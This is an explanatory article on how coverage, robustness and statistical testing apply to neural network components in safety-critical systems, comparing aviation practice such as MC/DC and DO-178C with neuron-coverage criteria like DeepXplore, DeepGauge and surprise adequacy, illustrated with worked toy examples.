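# Statistical testing, coverage and robustness for neural network components

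## What does test coverage show for ordinary software, and why does it fail for neural networks?

A neural network component is a trained neural network that does one job inside a larger system, such as detecting pedestrians for a vehicle. Coverage measurement, robustness testing and statistical testing provide evidence about how such a component will behave in use. Safety engineers had developed methods for gathering this evidence for ordinary software long before anyone proposed putting a neural network in a car or an aircraft. The most developed methods come from civil aviation, where developers must satisfy a regulator before their software flies. Many of the methods for neural networks try to adapt these earlier methods, or to replace them where they don't work.

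### Testing against requirements

Aviation software begins with written requirements, each of which should state a checkable behaviour. In requirements-based testing, engineers derive every test from a requirement. They choose an input, work out from the requirement what the output should be, run the program and compare the two. An output that breaks the requirement is a failure. For example, if an emergency brake has the requirement "brake if the radar or the camera reports an obstacle", an engineer can write tests before the program exists, because the requirement alone determines the correct output. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe calls a requirement this exact an actionable specification. Engineers can also deduce from such a specification what counts as undesired behaviour.

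Tests based on requirements can miss anything the program does beyond those requirements. Suppose a programmer has left in a workshop routine that releases the brakes when a certain service code arrives. No requirement mentions this service code, so no test supplies it, and the program passes every test. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) give this as one reason why testing every requirement does not test a program thoroughly, in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for aviation engineers. The requirements may also be incomplete, or not detailed enough to cover every behaviour that the programmers built.

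### Lines, branches and conditions

Test coverage is the share of a chosen set of items that the tests have exercised. In structural coverage, the items are parts of the program. Statement coverage counts the statements that have run at least once. Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, requires every decision, such as the test in an if-statement, to have come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

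The braking program should brake if the radar reports an obstacle (condition A) or the camera reports one (condition B). An engineer runs one test with A true and B false, and a second with both false. The program brakes only in the first, so branch coverage is complete. But B was false in both tests, so a program whose programmer forgot the camera and wrote "if A" would also pass.

For MC/DC, the engineer needs two tests that differ only in B and produce different outcomes. One test already has both A and B false, so the engineer adds one with A false and B true. The first two tests differ only in A and also produce different outcomes, so the three tests together achieve MC/DC. The third test exposes the missing camera.

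| Radar (A) | Camera (B) | Correct: A or B | Faulty: A only | Faulty: A or B, but not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | brake | brake | brake |
| false | false | no brake | no brake | no brake |
| false | true | brake | **no brake** | brake |
| true | true | brake | brake | **no brake** |

The last column shows that the tests can still miss a serious fault. A brake that stays off when both sensors see the obstacle passes all three tests. As Hayhurst and colleagues point out, only the fourth combination distinguishes the two versions, and MC/DC does not require it.

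Engineers accept this because testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests, while MC/DC usually needs only *n* + 1. Real avionics code contains decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC would usually need 37 tests. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* traces MC/DC to three aircraft programmes, whose engineers borrowed a method from hardware logic testing. They borrowed it as a compromise, because the committee behind the aviation standard wanted every logical expression fully explored but knew that this was impractical.

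MC/DC also does little to catch wrong numbers. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to check whether *x* is at most 5000. One test at −30,000 and one at 30,000 achieve full MC/DC, and both still pass if the programmer typed 500 instead. MC/DC can't detect the mistake because it measures the structure of the code, which is the same in either case. In ordinary software, good testers close this gap with extra tests near the boundary. The gap matters far more in a neural network, which consists almost entirely of numbers.

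### What aviation infers from code that no test reached

Developers of software for commercial aircraft normally follow the standard DO-178C to obtain approval. It grades software by how critical it is and sets a coverage requirement for each level. Level A, the most critical, requires MC/DC, Level B requires decision coverage, Level C requires statement coverage, and Level D requires no structural coverage. Under the standard, verification should show that the program meets its requirements. It should also provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", a phrase from the standard that the aerospace engineer Darren Cofer quotes on a slide (Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

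A companion document, DO-248C, explains the intent of structural coverage analysis in its frequently asked question 43. Holloway reports that the answer lists three purposes. The analysis checks how complete the requirements-based tests were, gives evidence that developers verified the code to the degree its level demands, and provides "a means to support demonstration of absence of unintended functions".

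Engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and only then look at which code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, the engineers may have missed a test, there may be a real requirement that nobody wrote down, or the code may do something that nobody asked for. The brake's workshop routine is an example of the last case. No test supplies the service code, so the routine's lines never run, and an engineer who reads the coverage report will see them. Somebody must then either justify the routine with a requirement and test it, or remove it.

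The order of these steps is essential. A tester who reads the source code, finds the branch for the service code and enters that service code to reach it will bring coverage to 100% and leave the routine in place. Question 44 of the same document rejects tests written from the source code in this way as a means of meeting the coverage objective. Hayhurst and colleagues say bluntly that coverage measures how good the requirements-based tests were, and that raising the number by other means defeats its purpose.

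The inference therefore requires that the tests come from requirements and that each behaviour of the program be located in an identifiable piece of its code. Where both conditions hold, full coverage is decent evidence, though the guidance claims only a greater level of confidence, not proof. When DO-178C was new, Holloway noted that no fatal accident of a commercial aircraft had been attributed to a software error. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading much as its designers had specified. DO-178C takes the safety requirements from an earlier analysis as given, and coverage cannot reveal a bad requirement.

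### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a large formula built from small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential study of how to test networks, used networks ranging from 52 neurons, for reading handwritten digits, to 94,059, for classifying photographs.

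A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts them in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a collection of examples. Developers influence the result through the examples and the layout of the network, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows.

Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, and the only good answer is a great many pictures of hummingbirds. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of experts advising on the use of such components in the United States, states the general rule that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. A specification made of examples is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every input that a camera might produce. Safety then depends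 on the assumption, which nothing in the training data guarantees, that the network's answer for an input between two examples will lie between the answers for those examples.

Engineers can write exact requirements for some networks because they already know how to do the same job by conventional means, as with collision avoidance for aircraft. Goodloe recommends starting with such cases. Exact requirements are hard to write for perception, the task for which developers most want networks.

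The fate of code coverage is easiest to see on a toy network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three neurons:

```
def relu(z):
    if z > 0:
        return z
    else:
        return 0

h1 = relu(x1 - x2)
h2 = relu(x2 - x1)
h3 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
```

A single test with the input (1, 0) gives the program 100% coverage on every criterion that aviation uses. The first neuron computes 1 − 0 = 1, which is positive, so the program takes the first branch and returns 1. The second computes 0 − 1 = −1, so the program takes the other branch and returns 0. The third computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is not greater than zero, so the program again returns 0. Every line has run, and the program has taken both branches of the if-statement. This also satisfies MC/DC, because the decision contains only one condition.

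If the third neuron subtracted 5 instead of 1, it would still return 0 on the input (1, 0), so the test result and the coverage report would stay the same. But on the input (2, 2), the original neuron returns 3 and the altered one returns 0. The two neurons compute different functions, and neither the test nor its coverage distinguishes them. This is the same problem as the mistyped 5000, except that this program consists almost entirely of such constants.

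The toy network's three neurons share one if-statement, but arguably each should have its own. Coverage would then need a second test, and (0, 2) completes it by switching the first neuron off and the other two on. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) argues that MC/DC is a poor fit for neural networks whichever activation function they use. With a smooth function such as the inverse tangent, a neuron contains no branch, so one test satisfies MC/DC. With ReLU, the paper argues, MC/DC becomes intractable because the possible branchings grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This second claim is overstated, because the exponential count applies to combinations of branches across the whole network. There are up to 8 combinations for three neurons, and up to 2<sup>14,888</sup> for the image classifier VGG-16, which has 14,888 neurons by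 Pei and colleagues' count. MC/DC applied to each if-statement separately requires only that each neuron be on in one test and off in another. The practical result is still close to what Cheng and colleagues feared, since this weak criterion is feasible but covering every combination is not.

Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs on each of 15 real networks, which handled handwritten digits, photographs, steering, and malware in documents and phone apps. In each network, the ten inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code, but no more than 34% of the neurons rose above the threshold the researchers had set for counting a neuron as covered. Line coverage is the weakest of the criteria, but the toy network suggests that measuring branch coverage would have made little difference.

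### Behaviour with no line of code behind it

Cofer describes the goal for airborne software as showing that it implements its requirements, "and nothing else". This rules out unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies and the developers did not intend. In the abstract of a later talk (Cofer, in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*), he explains that in conventionally developed software such behaviour belongs to an identifiable feature of the structure, such as particular lines of code. In a neural network, it may emerge from the training data, and a new kind of input may trigger it through activations that never occurred in training.

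The National Academies describe an image classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. No developer asked for this behavior, and nobody could find it by reading the program, because the same lines of code multiply and add for every image, whether the classifier labels it correctly or not. The network therefore has no separate snow-detection code that an engineer could delete, as they could delete the workshop routine from the brake program and keep the rest.

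In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer argues that engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour to its neurons or weights in the way certification requires, because layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices that lead back to particular requirements. He lists structural coverage among the methods that do not work, because 100% is too easy to reach and the result reveals neither unintended behaviour nor gaps in the data. Engineers can work out which requirement an unexecuted line in the brake program serves, but they usually cannot do this for a neuron, whether or not a test has activated it.

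Engineers can sometimes detect unintended behaviour in networks. The same slides describe a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which engineers examined with Marabou, a tool that checks mathematically whether a network satisfies a stated property. They found that at the minimum separation the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder. They could make this serious finding because they could say in advance exactly what the network ought to do. In the bear example, they would have needed to think of snow beforehand. Goodloe concludes that without actionable specifications or meaningful coverage measures, nobody can test that a component does what it should and has no unintended behaviour. Perception tasks by their nature lack such specifications. Researchers have been working on coverage measures since 2017, and only evidence can show whether those measures are meaningful.

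### Where the component will work, and how often it may fail

If the code provides so little evidence about a neural network, the argument for its reliability has to rely more on its inputs. Engineers describe these in two ways. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to be used. A driving system, for example, might be restricted to freeways in daylight and good weather. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component receives in use, that is, how often each situation comes up.

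A domain is easy to define for a network that reads a few sensors, each with a minimum and a maximum value. It is much harder to define for images, because a condition such as "good weather" can't be written as a range of pixel values. The component also needs its own domain, narrower than that of the surrounding system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a procedure for defining it, using collision avoidance as the example. Developers first define how and where the whole system will operate, then divide the system into functions and derive the learned component's domain from those functions.

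A failure rate has no meaning without a profile, because it is the probability that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution produces a failure. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If 2% of the pedestrians it encounters are out at night, it misses about 1.4% overall. In a city where that share is 30%, it misses 6.7%. The profile has changed, but the network has not, and neither has the operational design domain, provided that it included night driving all along. A difference between the distribution of inputs in testing and in use is called distribution shift. The National Academies' committee regards it as a frequent problem in medical imaging, where developers train a system on patients at a university hospital and then install it in one that treats veterans or a rural population.

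Cofer's team trained a network to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway using camera images. To provoke unsafe behaviour, they created a shift in the inputs by training it only on images taken in the morning and running it at four in the afternoon. A separate monitor then had to stop the unsafe behaviour. Full coverage of the code would not have warned of it.

George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97%, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Taken literally, an error rate of 3 to 5% would have to fall by a factor of 30 to 50 million to meet that target.

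The figures are not quite comparable, because accuracy is usually measured per input, such as one photograph, whereas aviation normally states its one-in-a-billion target per hour of flight. Not every error leads to an accident, either. A vehicle's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and a second sensor may detect what the first one missed. Good system design can therefore close part of the gap without any improvement in the network, though it would have to close a great deal of it. The comparison also understates the problem in one respect, because accuracy is an average. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told the same audience that safety engineers care about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high. The pedestrian detector above, for example, is 98.6% accurate in the first city but misses one in five people at night.

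Testing a network component for a job like this requires settling three questions that the old method settled through requirements and code. The first is what the tests should cover, if not lines and branches. The second is whether "robust" should mean that no small change to an input can make the component fail, or that such changes rarely do. The third is how low a failure rate a feasible number of tests can show.

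## How can coverage be measured inside a neural network?

A network runs nearly the same code for every input, but its activations change, and a tool can record all of them during a test. Measuring coverage from that record requires a list of items that the tests should exercise. In an ordinary program, these items are the statements and branches, which are fixed in number. Activations are continuous values with no natural divisions, so researchers have had to invent the items, and each invention borrows something different from code coverage.

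### Neurons in place of statements

Pei and colleagues made the most direct translation. A statement counts as covered once some test has run it. In neuron coverage, a neuron counts as covered once some test has raised its activation above a threshold *t*:

```
neuron coverage = (neurons n with activation(n, x) > t for at least one test x)
                  / (all neurons)
```

They reason that a neuron, like a statement, takes earlier results and passes on a new one, and that a neuron whose output is zero adds nothing to the next layer. (The formula in their paper has "for all" tests, but their text and measurements use "at least one".)

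One of their own examples is a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include a clown. Neuron coverage doesn't require one either, because a picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face would together cover both neurons.

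The toy network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons has the same problem. Here are six tests, with the activations that they produce:

| Test (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | on, off, off |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | off, on, off |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | off, off, on |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | on, off, on |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | off, on, on |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | off, off, off |

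At a threshold of 0, the tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) reach 100% neuron coverage but produce only three of the network's six possible on/off patterns. The inputs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) produce the other three. h1 and h2 are never on together, because h1 is on only when x1 is larger than x2 and h2 only when x2 is larger than x1. This rules out two of the eight patterns that three neurons could otherwise form.

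The patterns matter because a ReLU network computes one linear formula for all inputs that share a pattern, and generally a different formula for each pattern. If a later layer gave a wrong output whenever h1 and h3 were on together, the three tests with full neuron coverage would not reveal it. Random testing can miss patterns too. Both h1 and h2 are off only when x1 equals x2 exactly, which would almost never happen with randomly drawn decimal numbers.

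An obvious remedy is to measure the share of patterns that the tests have produced, which Sun, Huang and colleagues call safety coverage in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. They compare it to running every path through a program and consider it intractable. One of their digit-reading networks has 152 hidden neurons, in layers of 67, 22 and 63, and therefore up to 2<sup>152</sup> patterns, or about 6 × 10<sup>45</sup>.

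Many of those patterns may be impossible, as two of the eight were in the toy network, but this is of limited help. The 67 neurons of the first layer receive 784 pixels. If pixels could take any value, a tester could in general set each neuron's sum independently, so all 2<sup>67</sup> patterns would be possible in that layer alone. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than four million years. Real pixels have a minimum and maximum value, which rules some patterns out, but somebody has to work out which ones. An earlier version of the work, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes full safety coverage as NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case.

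Another difficulty is that coverage depends on the threshold. The three tests that cover the whole toy network at a threshold of 0 cover none of it at a threshold of 1, because no activation exceeds 1. A positive threshold also has no fixed meaning. Multiplying all the weights and constants of a ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten does not change the network's answers. In the toy network, however, it makes the activations ten times larger, so the same three tests reach 100% coverage at a threshold of 1.

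To handle differences in scale, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs, for each input, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The most active neuron in a layer therefore counts as covered at every threshold below 1, however weak its original activation was. The score depends on how a neuron's output compares with the others in its layer rather than on how strongly it responded.

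### Ranges, boundaries and the most active neurons

A single threshold treats an activation of 0.1 and one of 100 alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first run the training data through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest output. They call the range between them the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. From these they build several neuron coverage criteria:

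```
k-multisection coverage    = (sections reached, with each neuron's range cut into k)
                             / (k × number of neurons)
boundary coverage          = (neurons pushed above their range
                              + neurons pushed below it)
                             / (2 × number of neurons)
strong activation coverage = (neurons pushed above their range) / (number of neurons)
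top-k neuron coverage      = (neurons that were among the k most active in their layer
                              for at least one test) / (number of neurons)
top-k neuron patterns      = number of different combinations of top-k neurons,
                             taken over all layers
```

The first three resemble the old practice of dividing an input's range into parts and testing near the edges. In ordinary software, though, a requirement sets the edge, such as the limit of 5000 on *x*. Here no requirement sets the edge, which is just the largest value that the training data happened to produce.

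Suppose each neuron in the toy network ranged from 0 to 3 during training. A test at (4, 0) gives h1 an activation of 4, above its range, while h3 reaches only 3, which is still within its range. Strong activation coverage is then 1/3 and boundary coverage is 1/6. Boundary coverage can never exceed 1/2 on this network, because a ReLU neuron cannot output less than zero, the bottom of each range.

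The k-multisection score depends largely on *k*, the number of sections per neuron. On the toy network, the tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give every neuron just two values, 0 and 1, so the score is 20% with ten sections and 0.2% with a thousand. Each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so the score can't exceed the number of tests divided by *k*. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through the image classifier VGG-19. The score was 32.2% with 1,000 sections and 13.5% with 10,000, when the highest possible score was 50%.

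Strong activation coverage, the share of neurons that exceed their upper limits, is just as sensitive to where those limits are set. In a digit-recognition network with 148 neurons, the ordinary test images pushed 20 neurons (13.5%) above their limits. When Ma and colleagues raised each limit by half a standard deviation, the count fell to two, and when they raised it by a full standard deviation, the count fell to one.

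Top-k patterns come closer to counting combinations, but on a large network they hardly distinguish one test set from another. On VGG-19 at *k* = 1, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so the pattern count was almost the same as the number of photographs.

DeepCT, which *Themis* (2024) lists among the successors to neuron coverage, takes a middle course. It borrows from combinatorial testing and counts combinations of neurons within a layer. In the simplest version, the tests must produce every possible on/off combination for each pair of neurons. The toy network can produce 11 such combinations, and the first five tests in the table cover them all, although none of those tests turns every neuron off. Covering pairs is practical, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about two million combinations, but it doesn't account for behaviour that depends on three or more neurons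 at once.

### How one neuron affects the next layer

MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. Sun and colleagues carry this over by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In their sign-sign coverage, the items are pairs of connected neurons:

```
tests x and y cover the pair (a, b), where b is in the layer after a, if
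    a switches on or off between x and y,
    no other neuron in a's layer switches, and
    b switches on or off
```

The score is the share of pairs that the tests cover. The network with 152 hidden neurons has 2,860 pairs between its hidden layers, a manageable number compared with 2<sup>152</sup> patterns. Full sign-sign coverage also guarantees that each decision neuron is on at least once, because a neuron that switches between two tests must be on in one of them. To save work, Sun and colleagues try a version that considers only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision.

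Their worked example uses a small network with two inputs. The table shows the sums before ReLU for the three neurons of one layer and for one neuron, b, in the next. Under their definition, a neuron whose sum is exactly zero counts as on.

| Input | a1 | a2 | a3 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 (on) | 0 (on) | −0.1 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| (0, −1) | −1 (off) | 2 (on) | −1 (off) | −14 (off) |

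Only a1 switches in the first layer, and b switches too, so the two inputs cover the pair (a1, b). But b switches because a2 rises from 0 to 2, which doesn't count as a switch. The weights from a1 and a2 to b are 2 and −7. If a1 had turned off and nothing else had changed, b would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. With a2 at 2, b falls to −14.

The criterion does not isolate one neuron's effect in the way that MC/DC isolates one condition's, because a neuron held "on" can still have any positive activation, while a program condition held at "true" is completely fixed.

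Sun and colleagues recognise that on and off don't capture everything, so they add three variants in which the condition, the decision or both change markedly in value without switching. The developer has to set how large the change must be. In their experiments, they required a decision's value to at least double in one variant and to grow at least fivefold in another, and they describe these thresholds as empirical.

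### Distance from the training data

A coverage score for a whole test set is little help in judging whether any one test is worth running. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that a single input scores 1/*k* on k-multisection coverage, or less if some activations fall outside their range, and that the score does not show how far outside they fall. They propose measuring how much the network's activations on a test differ from its activations on the training data.

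They record the activations for an input as a list of numbers, the activation trace, and treat it as a point in space. For a classifier, they define the distance-based surprise of a test as a ratio:

```
surprise = (distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace of its class)
           / (distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class)
```

The class here is the one the network assigns. Suppose the toy network feeds a classifier that reports which input is larger, and the training data are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their traces are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are √2 apart. The test (1.5, 0.5) has the trace (1, 0, 1), at a distance of 1 from the nearer trace of its class, so its surprise is 1/√2, or about 0.7. The test (3, 0) has the trace (3, 0, 2), at a distance of 2√2, so its surprise is 2.

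The ratio requires classes, so it can't be used for a network that outputs a steering angle. For such networks, Kim and colleagues use a likelihood-based version. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every training trace, averages the heights of the bumps at the test's trace, and takes the negative logarithm, so a test whose trace is far from all the training traces gets a high value. To keep the calculation manageable, they use a single layer and drop neurons whose activations barely vary.

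Kim and colleagues choose an upper limit on surprise, divide the range below it into equal buckets, and define coverage as the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and two buckets, the tests (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 0) give 100% coverage. With the same limit and a thousand buckets they give 0.2%, and with two buckets and a limit of 4 they give 50%. Kim and colleagues want surprising tests, but they need the limit because surprise has no maximum and a very surprising input can be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals.

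The method resembles code coverage mostly in how it counts what has been covered. It has no fixed set of parts to exercise, and each test falls into only one bucket, whereas one run of a program can cover hundreds of statements. The method also assumes that networks fail more often on unfamiliar inputs. That is plausible, but it measures unfamiliarity from the network's own activations. If a classifier uses snow as evidence for a bear, a dog in the snow could produce almost the same activations as the bears in the training data. The test would then be rated unsurprising even though the network misclassifies the dog.

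### Paths through the network

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts another idea from code testing, path coverage, which is based on the whole route a run takes through a program's branches. A network has no such routes because every neuron takes part in every calculation, so neuron path coverage constructs them from the neurons that contributed most to a decision.

Xie and colleagues identify an input's critical decision path using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output. The technique divides the score of the class that the network chose among the neurons of the previous layer, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, keeping the total the same. In each layer, the path includes the most relevant neurons, added until their shares total more than a fraction α of the score.

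They extract a path for every training example, sort the paths of each class into a few clusters of similar ones, and merge each cluster into one typical path. A neuron stays in the merged path if it belongs to more than a fraction β of the cluster's paths. The structure-based version of the criterion compares a test's path with the merged paths of its class, one layer at a time:

```
similarity    = (neurons in both paths) / (neurons in at least one of them)
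path coverage = (similarity buckets reached)
                / (classes × clusters per class × layers × buckets)
```

An activation-based version records coverage in the same way but replaces similarity with the distance between the test's activations along the merged path and those of the most similar training example in the cluster. Xie and colleagues compare the structure-based version to control flow in a program (which parts run) and the activation-based version to data flow (which values pass through those parts).

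Of these criteria, this one comes closest to addressing why the network gave its answer. But the path is an interpretation, and its width depends on α. In one image classifier, raising α from 0.7 to 1 increased the average path from 10% of each layer's neurons to 34%. Xie and colleagues choose the settings by experiment. Zeroing the neurons on a path should change the prediction, while zeroing all the others should not.

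Full coverage may also be impossible whatever tests are used. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity can take at most 33 different values, so most of the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues use would stay empty.

### Statistics in place of counts

Most of these scores depend on a setting that somebody has to choose. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, complain that the results are highly sensitive to such settings and that the literature gives little guidance on them. They also reject the comparison between neurons and statements. A statement that doesn't run has no effect, but a neuron below the threshold can still influence the answer, and the neurons in a layer work together. Their replacement, neural coverage or NLC, has no threshold and no buckets. It measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how they vary together:

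```
NLC = sum over layers of (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all neurons i and j)
```

Here *m* is the number of neurons in the layer, and cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of neurons *i* and *j*, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the usual measure of spread.

In the toy network, the tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give each neuron a variance of 2/9 and each pair a covariance of −1/9. The absolute values across the covariance matrix sum to 4/3, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of about 0.15. With all six tests from the table, the NLC rises to 0.25. Neuron coverage is already 100% after three tests, so the other three cannot increase it.

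New tests can also reduce a variance, for example by repeating what earlier tests did. Yuan and colleagues therefore update the measure only when it increases. Updating it requires only the number of earlier tests, their mean activations and their covariances, whereas surprise coverage compares every new test with all the training traces.

NLC has no maximum, so it doesn't measure what share of a network's behavior has been tested. It can rank two sets of tests on the same network, but no score shows that testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a score which has stopped rising indicates nearly full exploration, though it may only mean that the current source of tests has stopped producing new behavior. Rescaling a layer's activations also changes the score, even when the network's output stays the same. Multiplying the activations by ten multiplies that layer's contribution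 to the score by a hundred.

The most serious loss is detail. An engineer can see from the brake program's coverage report exactly which lines never ran, but can't find anything comparable in a sum of covariances.

In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe a compromise that keeps a list of items to cover. Their tool summarises each layer's activations in a few combined features, two by default, and divides each feature into intervals. The tests must reach every interval often enough that none is rare.

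K-SNAC, which Woo, Shin and colleagues, in *K-SNAC*, proposed in 2025, is a smaller repair, aimed at strong activation coverage. That criterion uses the largest activation seen in training as its threshold, so a single odd training image can set it. It also rewards sheer quantity. If the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the largest activation among all of them is equally likely to belong to any input, which gives:

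```
probability that the tests cover a neuron ≈ tests / (training inputs + tests)
```

The standard digit dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so chance alone would give a score of about 14%. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% and 14.9% on two of their digit classifiers. However, their smallest network scored 38.5%, and their photograph classifiers also scored well above the level expected by chance, so chance does not fully explain the results.

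Woo and colleagues replace the maximum with a threshold set at the mean plus *k* standard deviations of the neuron's sum before ReLU, calculated over the training data, so a single unusual image barely changes it. If those sums are normally distributed, 5% of inputs exceed the threshold at *k* = 1.645 and 1% exceed it at *k* = 2.326.

But the repaired score depends on the number of tests. If 1% of inputs exceed a neuron's threshold, the chance that 1,000 independent tests all fail to cover it is about 1 in 23,000. A test set of ordinary size should therefore score close to 100% almost regardless of its content, and any shortfall would come mainly from neurons whose sums do not follow a bell curve. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that the curve is only an approximation, that the right *k* may depend on the number of tests, and that there is no theory for choosing it.

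### How a tool uses a criterion to generate tests

A coverage criterion can also direct the search for new tests. Berthier and colleagues describe a loop in which a tool picks an item that the tests have not covered, and a search engine alters an existing input until it covers that item. An oracle then checks whether the new input is realistic enough and whether the network handles it correctly. If the input is realistic enough, the tool adds it to the test set and picks the next item.

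For many networks the search can follow a gradient, which measures how a neuron's sum changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the toy network has been tested only on (1, 0), and the tool is searching for an input that switches h2 on. The sum for h2 is x2 − x1, which is −1 for this test. It grows fastest if x2 rises and x1 falls by the same amount. Changing each by 0.75 gives (0.25, 0.75), where the sum is 0.5 and h2 is on. The tool has to follow the sum rather than the activation, because ReLU's output stays flat at zero while the neuron is off.

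Sun and colleagues also use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. This works because a ReLU network is linear while its on/off pattern stays fixed. The tool writes the wanted pattern as a set of constraints and looks for the smallest change to the image that satisfies them. This finds a solution if one exists for the chosen pattern, but it is slow on very large networks, so Sun and colleagues use gradients for those. Other tools make random changes and use the coverage criterion to guide them. According to *RobOT* (2021), DeepHunter does this with the criteria of Ma and colleagues.

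The oracle is a weak point because nobody has labelled the new image. Berthier and colleagues assume that an image very close to a correctly classified one should get the same label, and count a different label as a failure. Pei and colleagues run several networks trained for the same task. Their search raises an uncovered neuron's activation while lowering one network's confidence in the original answer and keeping the others' confidence high. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but this check misses any mistake they all share.

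Berthier and colleagues demonstrated the loop on small pictures of clothing. A single picture gave 36.5% neuron coverage. The tool changed one pixel to switch on a chosen neuron in the first layer, which raised coverage to 37.0%. After 100 rounds, coverage had reached 56.9% and the tool had produced 92 new pictures, four of which the network misclassified. Under sign-sign coverage, the first successful round raised the score by one part in 116,000, or less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

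Some coverage items may be impossible to reach. Pei and colleagues found certain neurons so hard to activate that they excluded whole layers when timing how quickly their tool reached 100% coverage. Engineers must justify or remove code that no test reaches, but no such rule exists for neurons.

Aviation engineers choose their tests first and measure coverage afterwards. Generating tests this way also reverses that order, because the tool alters pixels to raise the coverage score. The inputs it finds may expose real failures, but the resulting score no longer indicates how thorough the original tests were. Woo and colleagues likewise treat coverage as a diagnostic rather than a target. Anyone who wants to use it as aviation does would have to measure it on tests chosen beforehand for other reasons.

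## Does coverage inside the network predict which tests find failures?

A coverage score is useful to a tester if test sets with higher scores tend to find more failures. The inventors of several criteria, including Ma and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, offered indirect evidence of this. They took an ordinary test set, added inputs that an algorithm had altered to fool the network, and showed that coverage rose. But coverage can rise in such an experiment for reasons that have little to do with finding failures.

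### Suite size and the choice of failures

One reason neuron coverage and failures can rise together is the number of tests. Adding tests never lowers coverage, and it usually finds more failures. Suppose that 2% of inputs make a network fail. A random set of 100 inputs finds about 2 failures and a random set of 1,000 finds about 20, and the larger set almost certainly has higher coverage too. Coverage and failures would therefore rise together across sets of different sizes even if coverage added no information beyond the number of tests, so a fair comparison has to use sets of the same size.

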